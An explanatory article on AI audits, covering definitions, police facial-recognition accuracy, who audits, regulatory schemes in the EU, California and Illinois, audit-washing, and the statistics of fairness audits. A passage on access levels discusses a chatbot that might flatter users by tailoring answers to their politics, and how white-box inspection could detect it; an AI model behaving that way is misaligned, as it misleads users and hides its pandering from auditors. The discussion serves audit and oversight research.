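# AI Audits: Why Institutions Adopted Them and How They Examine Sociotechnical Systems

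## What an AI audit is

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for the findings. Regulators, consulting firms, journalists, campaign groups and academics carry out audits. They have examined software that screens job applicants, ranks search results, scores criminal defendants and matches faces. The field is young, and its members still disagree about who counts as an auditor and what counts as an audit.

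Audits exist partly because a system's code rarely shows how the system affects people. British police have been able to search the Police National Database by face since 2014. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns possible matches from photographs on file. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software for accuracy and for differences between demographic groups. At one of the lower match settings, the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for black subjects, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

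Nobody could have worked out those figures from the program alone, because they depend partly on a threshold, a number between 0 and 1. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the system disregards any pair of faces whose similarity score falls below that number. Operators can change the threshold, and lowering it produces more true matches but also more false ones. Computer Weekly reported that when the laboratory tested a different police system, Neoface, a statistically significant racial imbalance in false matches began to appear as the threshold dropped to 0.58 and 0.56. A false match does the most harm when an officer acts on it. In November 2026 police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was a lead to check rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful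 Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action.

### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys audits by academics, journalists, law firms, consultancies, governments and civil society, and sets four conditions that work must meet to be called an audit.

The assessor must be independent, meaning operationally separate from the team that engineered the system. Employees of the same company can qualify if they are separate enough. The audit must also have a named target, which can be a particular product, model or dataset, or an open-source stand-in for one. For example, one audit of Proctorio, a commercial exam-monitoring product, examined OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it. A model that researchers trained themselves to make a general point does not count. The auditor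 must then compare the target with stated expectations, which may be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as specific as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice. Under that rule, a group's selection rate (the share of its members who receive the favourable decision) should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Finally, the purpose must be accountability, so that the result informs a judgement with consequences for the system or its owner. This excludes much academic work that measures fairness or safety in the abstract.

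Other definitions set different conditions. The Marquand House Collective, a group of scholars who published the book *Auditing AI* in 2026, defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. This definition does not mention independence. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes it, but treats independence as the main issue in choosing an auditor. Danaé Metaxa, a member of the group, gives a narrower definition in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), in which an auditor probes a system without direct access to its internals and infers how it works from its outputs. Under that definition, inspecting a company's own records would not be an audit. The four conditions seem more useful because they depend on who makes the assessment and what it is for, so a statistical test, a round of interviews and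 a review of documents can all qualify.

Several related activities use these techniques, and Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people often use their names interchangeably. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A benchmark score isn't tied to a particular deployment, and nobody is accountable for it, though an auditor may use the benchmark as a measuring tool. Bogen warns that measurements of a model alone often have "only tenuous relationships with downstream impacts".

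An impact assessment describes what a system might do, or has done, to the people it affects. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes risk assessment, done before launch, from impact evaluation, done afterwards. The organisation that wants to use the system often writes the assessment itself. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as passed, required companies to describe their intended uses, the likely risks and how they planned to reduce those risks. An auditor could check whether such a description is true.

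Ordinary product testing fails the independence condition. Diakopoulos prefers to call checks by the product team "evaluation" or "assurance". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" differently in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They mean a review by people outside the team that built the system, covering both how developers made it and the outcomes, and continuing throughout the system's life. They reserve "audit" for checks on outcomes, mostly after launch and mostly to find fault, but acknowledge that other researchers call all of this auditing.

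### Two older practices with the same name

Much of the disagreement comes from the word's history. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) dates the modern financial audit to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Professional bodies that certified auditors soon followed. Safety auditing grew out of the same century's factories and pressure from organised workers. A safety auditor checks what happens on site against company policy and the law.

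In both trades, the auditor verifies claims made by the auditee, the organisation under examination. People who come to AI auditing from this background expect published standards, accredited auditors and access to the records. The comparison with AI fails first on access. Metaxa points out that a company under financial audit has to hand over its data, while AI auditors typically work without the auditee's consent or cooperation. The verification tradition also has weaknesses. Mökander draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power's argument that a financial audit mainly produces comfort, and notes that safety audits can become box-ticking that leaves people feeling safer than they are.

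In the social sciences, an "audit study" is a field experiment in which researchers vary one characteristic of otherwise similar people and record how others treat them. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied only the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to bring a callback than those with black-sounding names. Asking the employers' permission would have spoiled the experiment. The researchers were looking for conduct that employers would deny or might not know about, and had no claim by the employers to verify.

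People who come to AI from this side expect auditors to measure a difference between groups without the auditee's help and to publish it whether or not the auditee approves. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in 2018, when they showed that systems for classifying faces by gender were significantly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

Mökander sees a deep tension between professional firms, which audit to reassure, and activist researchers, who audit to expose problems. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, Local Law 144, combines the two traditions. Much as a company must have its accounts audited, an employer must have an independent auditor complete a bias audit no more than a year before it uses the software. But the auditor calculates an impact ratio, a measure from the study of discrimination that divides a group's selection rate by that of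 the most selected group. Employers can read the results as clearance to use the software, but rejected applicants can also read them as evidence of discrimination.

### Who does the auditing

An internal audit is done by the auditee's own staff, separate from the team that built the system. In a contracted audit, a separate firm or body does the work under an agreement with the auditee. In an outside audit, the work is done by researchers, journalists, civil-society groups or others with no contract with the auditee.

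Published sources use "internal", "external" and "third-party" inconsistently. They disagree most about which term fits a hired firm, the kind of auditor legislators usually have in mind.

| Who examines the system | Birhane and colleagues | Bogen | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee's staff, outside the building team (internal audit) | internal | first party | third-party, if one takes their definition literally |
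| A firm under contract to the auditee (contracted audit) | internal | second party | third-party |
| Researchers or journalists with no contract (outside audit) | external | third party | third-party |

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, calls the firms that platforms hire to audit them "independent auditors". Birhane and colleagues classify the same firms as internal because they are under contract to the platforms they audit. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "independent third-party audit" unless they know who chose the auditor and on what terms. Bogen suggests asking whether the audited organization controls which systems the auditor sees, what questions the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are published. HireVue, a maker of hiring software, set the scope of an audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA, and critics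 later accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis.

More independent auditors usually have less access to the system. Staff and hired firms can examine its internals and begin before launch. Outsiders mostly have to wait until the product is in public use, but they choose their own questions and publish their own findings. Regulators differ somewhat from both groups because some can demand access by law, without a contract.

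### Stages and targets

Birhane and colleagues describe four stages of an audit: finding the harm, setting the standard, analysing performance and communicating the result. Not every audit includes all four or follows that order, and in one early case a stage came late. In 1960 American Airlines developed SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents. According to Metaxa, rival airlines noticed that flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They compiled data on the pattern, and in 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation.

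The rivals had evidence of harm, an analysis of it and an audience, but no rule prohibited what they had measured. In Metaxa's paraphrase, American's president replied that of course the system favoured his airline, since that was why the company had developed it. The Board eventually provided a rule by banning what it called "display bias". If an auditor has no audit criterion, meaning a specific, checkable requirement against which to judge the evidence, the auditee can accept all the measurements without changing anything.

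Auditors also decide how much of a system to examine. A data audit examines a dataset, often one that many developers train on. The creators of the image collection 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after one such audit. A product or model audit examines how a particular system handles its inputs. Birhane and colleagues use "ecosystem audit" for work on the wider setting, such as a study in which researchers held workshops with front-line workers and families affected by child-welfare algorithms. Ecosystem audits are rare. The survey covered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, and only 15 of the abstracts were for audits of this kind. Mökander would add audits of the organisation itself, to check whether a company's governance and quality controls are adequate. In the police case, the laboratory tested a product and the inspectors examined the setting, so neither could have made the other's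 findings.

### Where harm can enter

The police case involves a sociotechnical system, which is a technical system together with the people, rules and institutions that produce its effects. Safety engineers have long taken a similar view of accidents. Mökander notes that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than component failure. With AI, harm can arise at eight points.

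1. The choice of problem. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still do wrong by the people who depend on it, as SABRE did.
2. The data. Mökander retells a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil, in which a woman with a competitive CV could not find work. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and put an alleged criminal offence in her file.
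3. The proxy label, which is the measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of what its users care about. Developers who want to predict crime, for instance, usually have records of arrests, and arrests also depend on where the police patrol.
4. The model. It may make more mistakes about some groups than others, as the gender classifiers did.
5. The decision threshold. Operators who lower it accept more false matches, and the extra ones may fall mostly on one group.
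6. Human use. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors found officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them, quite apart from those who took a match for proof.
7. Organisational policy. Managers decide which tools their staff use and which records to keep. The inspectors found custody photographs on file that the police should have deleted, and Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* concerns pressure from the forces themselves.
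8. Complaint or appeal. An error lasts longer when the person it affects never learns of it or has nowhere to take it. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union went to court and obtained an injunction to stop cuts that an algorithm had made to welfare for people with developmental disabilities.

These points interact, which makes the source of a harm hard to trace. A cautious threshold can hide a model's uneven accuracy, and a careful investigator can catch a false match that a careless one would act on. An auditor who measures only final outcomes sees the combined effect and cannot tell which part to repair, while one who tests a single point learns little about the other seven. The Home Office told reporters that it had bought a new face-matching algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to the story in the AI Incident Database. If that holds up in use, the new algorithm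 addresses bias in the model, but it won't change the mind of an investigator who believes that a match is evidence.

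## Why institutions adopted AI audits and certification

The public had only the Home Office's word that its new face-matching algorithm was fair. Companies and governments have usually vouched for their own AI in this way, and for much of the past decade they did so by publishing lists of principles. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) cites studies that listed about 84 such documents in 2019 and analysed 200 in 2023. In 2020 alone, 23 new sets appeared, most of them from private companies. Many of the lists name the same values, such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination.

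Readers could not check these lists. If a lender promised that its credit model was fair, customers did not know which measure of fairness it meant or whether anyone had tested the model against it. Nandi argues that this happened because people debated what AI ethics should contain far more than how to carry it out, and because nobody could enforce the results.

Researchers call this the principles-to-practice gap. Company staff who wanted to follow a principle often did not know what it required, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had followed it. An audit mainly solves the outsiders' problem, but it also helps staff indirectly, because someone has to write down a checkable requirement before an auditor can begin.

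### Pressure from above and from below

Mökander attributes the turn to audits to two converging pressures, one of which comes from above, from governments. A regulator that threatens fines has to find out what a company is doing, and an audit is one way to do so. He adds that politicians want AI audited partly because their legitimacy depends on dealing with its harms, whereas British investors in the 1840s wanted audited accounts to protect their own money. The governors who signed the American laws of 2026 gave political reasons of this kind. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) quotes JB Pritzker of Illinois as saying that states had to protect people because the federal government was "unwilling to step in". Gavin Newsom of California cited concerns from "recent incidents".

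Companies push for AI audits mostly out of self-interest. Mökander gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that collected billions of pictures from social media without users' consent. After investigators revealed this in 2020, the company faced a public backlash, lawsuits and eventually a settlement that barred it from selling its technology to private companies in the United States. It remains unclear whether Clearview broke the law, so it might have passed an audit that checked only legal compliance. A company that fears similar consequences has a reason to let auditors examine what it is building and why, as well as whether the software works. Companies can also advertise a good audit result, much as food makers print nutrition labels.

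Buyers, insurers and investors add to the pressure for audits and certification. A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually can't inspect the model. It can send every supplier a questionnaire or ask them all for the same certificate, as many firms already do for information security. California now requires AI suppliers who want state contracts to address risks such as bias and civil-rights violations, according to Fox-Sowell. An insurer has to price the risk of harm before it has many claims to learn from, and an inspection can partly make up for the missing record. American fire insurers used inspections this way in the 1890s, when they paid for Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Investors want to know about liabilities that could reduce the value of their shares.

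All of these parties are asking about their own risks. A job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is not a party to any of these deals, and an audit designed for an insurer will mainly check for harms that lead to claims. She benefits from it only if someone else would lose money or votes because of her loss. Mökander's account explains why people want audits, and he expressly leaves the question of whether they work to other researchers.

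### From a principle to a certificate

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets a published standard. To get from a principle to certification, people have to turn the principle into an audit criterion, collect evidence, make a judgement and publish a statement. Some of the principle is lost at each step. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applications might be audited for "human oversight", a common entry in lists of principles.

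The principle might be "People should stay in control of important decisions." That covers a recruiter's power over the software, an applicant's chance to put her case to a person, and perhaps whether software should screen applicants at all.

An auditor can't test a sentence like that, so someone has to write a narrower one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is somewhat narrower. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. For the screening software, the criterion might become that a trained recruiter can reverse any rejection before the applicant receives it. This leaves out the applicant's hearing and the question of whether to use the software at all. It also doesn't require that recruiters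 have enough time to review each rejection, so the software could meet the criterion even if a recruiter had to clear 400 files by lunchtime.

The auditor then watches a demonstration of the reversal button, reads the training records and asks for a log of decisions. Suppose the log shows that recruiters reversed 12 of 2,000 rejections, or 0.6 per cent. That could mean the software was nearly always right, or that the recruiters clicked through without reading. To find out which, the auditor could slip some plainly wrong rejections into the queue and see how many the recruiters catch. This test would cost more, and the criterion doesn't require it.

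The button works, and 46 of the 50 recruiters have had the training. The company promises to train the other four, so she records a minor shortfall and passes it. Her doubts about the log don't affect the result, because the criterion covers only whether recruiters can reverse a rejection.

The certifier issues a certificate that names the company, the standard and the activities covered. The company then announces "certified responsible AI" on its website. A rejected applicant who reads this may well believe that a person considered her application. Nobody has lied to her, but she doesn't have the criterion or the evidence she would need to find out what the auditor established.

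The British police software would meet a criterion like this one, since even an officer who mistakes a match for proof can discard the match.

### Four schemes compared

New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act already require audits of certain kinds of software and platforms. The schemes below are newer or broader, and they differ most in who does the checking and how much the public sees.

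| Scheme | Who is examined | Against what | By whom | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that makes or uses AI and applies | The standard's rules for managing AI | A certification body | The applicant | The certificate and its scope |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems | The Act's requirements for those systems | Often the maker itself; otherwise an authorised body or a regulator | The maker | A declaration, the CE mark and, for many systems, a database entry |
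| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that choose to have an audit | State law, under standards still to come | A registered auditor | Usually the party assessed | A register of auditors |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | The largest AI developers | The Act's safety duties, including the developer's own framework | An independent third party | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |

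The party under examination pays in every case, an arrangement whose effect on auditors' honesty economists have tested in other industries.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and effects on people, and how they correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation must justify any it leaves out. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on differences between groups, so one certified company could sell much less accurate software than another.

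ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies, usually supervised by a national accreditation body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra rules for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including how much their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. It builds on general rules that forbid a certifier from certifying a management system it advised the client on. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check at least once a year. The applicant chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer has to check the scope.

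### Conformity assessment in the EU

A conformity assessment shows that a product or system meets specified requirements. The AI Act requires one before a company puts a high-risk system on the EU market, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Mökander read the first draft, from 2021, as outlining an EU-wide auditing system in which independent third parties would assess certain high-risk systems. The final law makes much less use of third parties.

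Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas in which AI counts as high-risk. For areas 2 to 8, the maker assesses its own system in a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*), meaning an organisation that an EU government has authorised to carry out assessments. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration and justice among those seven areas. A company that sells hiring software in Europe will therefore assess its own product.

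The maker must verify its own quality management, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it designed the system as documented (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). None of these steps requires the checkers to be separate from the team that built the system, so the check may not count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' independence condition.

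The remaining area is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their makers may assess their own systems if they have fully applied official European standards, and must otherwise bring in a notified body, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*. When a notified body is required and the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public regulator takes that role. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys, follows the procedure for that product. Amendments passed in 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allow bodies that already assess such products to check the AI requirements and the maker's quality management in the same process.

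The amendments also delayed the rules for the eight listed areas, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect six days before that, on 27 July, and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU legislators had required conformity assessments before there were enough technical standards to assess against. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in writing those standards and in setting up national arrangements for the assessments among the reasons for the postponement.

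### California and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, explicitly states that it doesn't require any company to have an audit (the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces the text in *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary, although Fox-Sowell's news report refers to "new audit requirements". The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI. These auditors may charge the company they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also publish a notice that the state does not endorse any AI system.

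A company might still want such an audit in case someone sues it. Under SB 813, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary by the legislation tracker LegiPlex, describes a legal presumption in an earlier draft that could have shielded developers of certified models. A later draft, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, provided for a state commission that would publish minimum standards and "advanced safety standards". Neither provision survived, so a court can decide for itself how much weight to give the audit as evidence.

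The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It creates a public register by 1 January 2029 and from that date bans unregistered people from selling or conducting a "covered" audit, SB 813's term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives the report to the auditee, and the official digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions no duty to publish it. A draft of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final version describes a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit.

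Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when Governor Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. From 1 January 2028, each company must also hire an auditor every year to check that it complies with the Act.

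Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require auditors to read the material on the premises and can restrict the notes they take. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

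That is more than the other three schemes make public. The criterion is the weaker part because the developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but mostly leaves the content to the company. The auditor can report a company that ignores its own threshold, but has little basis for objecting if the threshold was set too high. The Act also does not specify how certain the auditor must be, though researchers have proposed graded assurance levels for such work.

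The federal government has no equivalent law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, surveys bills in Congress and industry proposals alongside the state laws. Some proposals would license private assessors, while others would set up a single testing body or place outsiders inside the companies. Illinois's agency may accept compliance with a future federal law in place of the state's own Act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits of comparable strength.

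### Comfort or control

Supporters rely heavily on a comparison with accounting. The campaign group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that an accounting firm stakes its reputation on every set of accounts it signs. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The example also weakens the argument, because Andersen still signed the books and was punished only after investors had lost their money. Accountants also have settled rules for what counts as revenue or debt, while AI assessors have nothing comparable. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. The group makes a more modest and more convincing case for outside assessors, which is that they may have fewer conflicts of interest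 than a company's staff and that they bring expertise the company lacks.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British institutions, makes the best-known argument that audits comfort people whether or not anyone has gained control over the activity being audited. Power called this a ritual of verification. Auditors cannot recheck everything an organisation does, so they check its controls, meaning its procedures, records and signatures. Managers learn what auditors look for and produce more of it. People who read the final opinion can't easily tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, because both end in much the same short statement. When an organisation with clean audits fails, officials tend to order more auditing, and few people ask whether auditing works.

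ISO/IEC 42001 and the Illinois law are both open to this objection, since their auditors examine procedures and internal controls. Mökander's partial reply is that regular, visible procedures can build trust between parties whose interests conflict, even though no audit can remove every risk. It also makes sense to examine an organisation's procedures because many accidents begin with bad requirements or mishandling. But an audit should reassure people only if bad practice makes a clean report harder to get.

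In at least one case, an outside assessment apparently missed a company's legal problems. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often makes the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against the company several times during the period it covered, and some of those rulings suggested that Google had broken federal wiretapping law. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the think tank German Marshall Fund, describes the case and points out that such assessments compare a company with its own goals rather than an external standard. An Illinois auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework will be in a similar position, except that the Act dictates the topics.

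The German Marshall Fund uses the case to illustrate audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than it is. Similarly, according to Nandi, critics of the HireVue audit objected that the company kept the final report under a non-disclosure agreement and quoted part of it in a way that implied its products were free from bias.

Facebook's civil rights audit failed for a different reason: nobody could force the company to adopt all the auditors' proposals. Under pressure from Congress and campaigners, Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their final report, published in July 2020, the auditors harshly criticized the company and called its decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then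 the company's chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent and critical, but still sees a risk of audit-washing because Facebook had no fixed standard to meet and faced no penalty.

Its remedy is to set clear standards for audits and qualifications for auditors, and to give auditors access to data. Industry groups have used the lack of standards to argue for delay. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register of auditors was "premature" and would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California's timetable partly addresses this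 objection, because the criteria for verification organisations are due a year before the ban on unregistered auditors begins.

A clear external standard might well have changed the Google assessment. It would have helped Facebook's critics less, because they already had a damning report and needed someone to act on it. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

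A badly designed scheme could also leave the public worse off than having none. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that it might "do more to protect AI companies than people". It is also unclear who will carry out the audits. A column published under the name Bramwell, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complains that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence from the developers.

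## What an auditor can establish in theory and simulation

Auditors rarely see everything a system does. An auditor of hiring software sees the decisions on some applicants over some period and must estimate from them how the software treats applicants in general. She also usually depends on the auditee for this evidence, so it can be misleading in ways that a larger sample won't fix.

### Sampling error

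Suppose the software invites 30 per cent of one group of applicants to interview and 24 per cent of another. The gap in selection rates is 0.06, and the impact ratio is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. (Other measures of fairness compare error rates, and can conflict with this one.) A different sample of applicants would have given slightly different rates. The standard error of the gap measures how much it typically varies from sample to sample:

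SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

Here p₁ and p₀ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people sampled from each group.

With 100 people per group, the standard error is about 0.063. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.06 to 0.18. The data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the second group to an advantage for the first group three times the one measured. Increasing each group tenfold, to 1,000 people, makes the interval only about a third as wide. It then runs from about 0.02 to 0.10, and the auditor can say with some confidence that the first group does better.

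An auditor can work out beforehand how many people she needs data on. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for several measures of fairness. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.06 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the formula requires about 855 people in each group. With 100 in each, she would detect it about one time in six. Some measures need more data than others. In the paper's test on a model that predicts income, comparing true positive rates (the share of genuinely positive cases that the model identifies) took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

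These formulas assume a random sample from the population the system will judge. If an employer supplies records from one unusual hiring round, more records from that round won't make the sample representative. If the records omit race or sex, the auditor may only be able to put bounds on the gap.

### Who has to prove what

New York's rules for Local Law 144 call for enough historical data to make the bias audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that this phrase means little until someone decides what the auditor should presume. If she presumes that the software complies unless the data show otherwise, and the law tolerates no gap, the employer in the example passes with 100 applicants per group and fails with 1,000, so it benefits from handing over as little data as possible. The requirement also makes no sense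 for fair software, because a statistical test can only reject a presumption, not confirm it.

The auditor could instead presume that the software breaks the rule until the company shows that the gap is below some limit. If the limit were 0.12, the company would fail with the smaller sample, whose interval reaches 0.18, but pass with the larger one. The company would therefore want to supply more data. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer this version because it lets them conclude that a model is fair.

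### Small groups

Sampling error is worst for subgroups defined by several attributes at once, such as older black women. *meval* (2025), a paper on a statistical toolbox, notes that combining attributes produces "combinatorially many subgroups", some of them very small. Two sexes, six categories of race and five age bands make 60 subgroups, so 2,000 applicants would leave an average of 33 people in each. An auditor who tests all 60 at the 5 per cent level should expect about three false alarms even if the software is perfectly fair.

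When a group is very small, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how lopsided decisions must be to reach significance for a group of a given size. Suppose a system rejects half of all applicants, including all four members of some group. This is the worst possible result for that group, but it would happen by chance one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time, which misses the 5 per cent threshold for significance. Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, is also unreliable for extremely small samples, according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025).

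*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a simulation with a built-in gap of 0.15. The test detected the gap in about 9 per cent of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95 per cent when it had 120. The paper recommends that auditors treat a group too small to test as unresolved, which seems right, since readers easily take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Auditors can gather more data or merge similar groups, though merging may hide the disparity they are looking for. Otherwise they need evidence of how the system reaches its decisions, such as which features it uses, and they can't get that from its outputs alone.

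### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Measure selection rates and errors |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | See how close a decision was |
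| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Search systematically for failures and hidden capabilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and help from staff | Trace a fault to a choice the developers made |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds system logs and interviews to the fourth category of evidence. The first three categories all concern the model, so an auditor will probably need the fourth if the harm comes from a badly chosen proxy label or from staff who follow the software blindly. She may also need it from more than one company because, as Diakopoulos notes, firms often build their products on models supplied by others.

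### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The training data can't show on its own how the finished system behaves, and neither can the training procedure or the model's design. For example, developers can train many different models on the same data, and these can differ in accuracy and fairness. Black-box tests let auditors examine the finished model without exposing trade secrets. Auditors can run them before launch, on cases that have not yet arisen, and reuse them when the company changes the model's design.

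Cen and Alur accept that such tests leave gaps. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting.

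Casper and colleagues start from gaps in what testing can show. A modern AI system accepts too many possible inputs for testers to try them all, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. Testers who see only the final output can't tell whether the model behaved well or a separate filter caught its mistake. When they find a fault, they learn little about how to fix it.

One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can find no sign of this in many conversations, but a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander to either group.

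The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say black-box access is a minimum and not always sufficient. They doubt that a Local Law 144 audit needs more access than that, because the law concerns selection rates. Casper and colleagues write mostly about large general-purpose models, where one rare failure may matter more than any average. Each position seems right for the audits it addresses.

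Black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice only if the auditee lets the auditor test the same system it uses on everyone else. Cen and Alur claim that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior, but they also list manipulation among the problems still to solve.

### When the auditee knows the test

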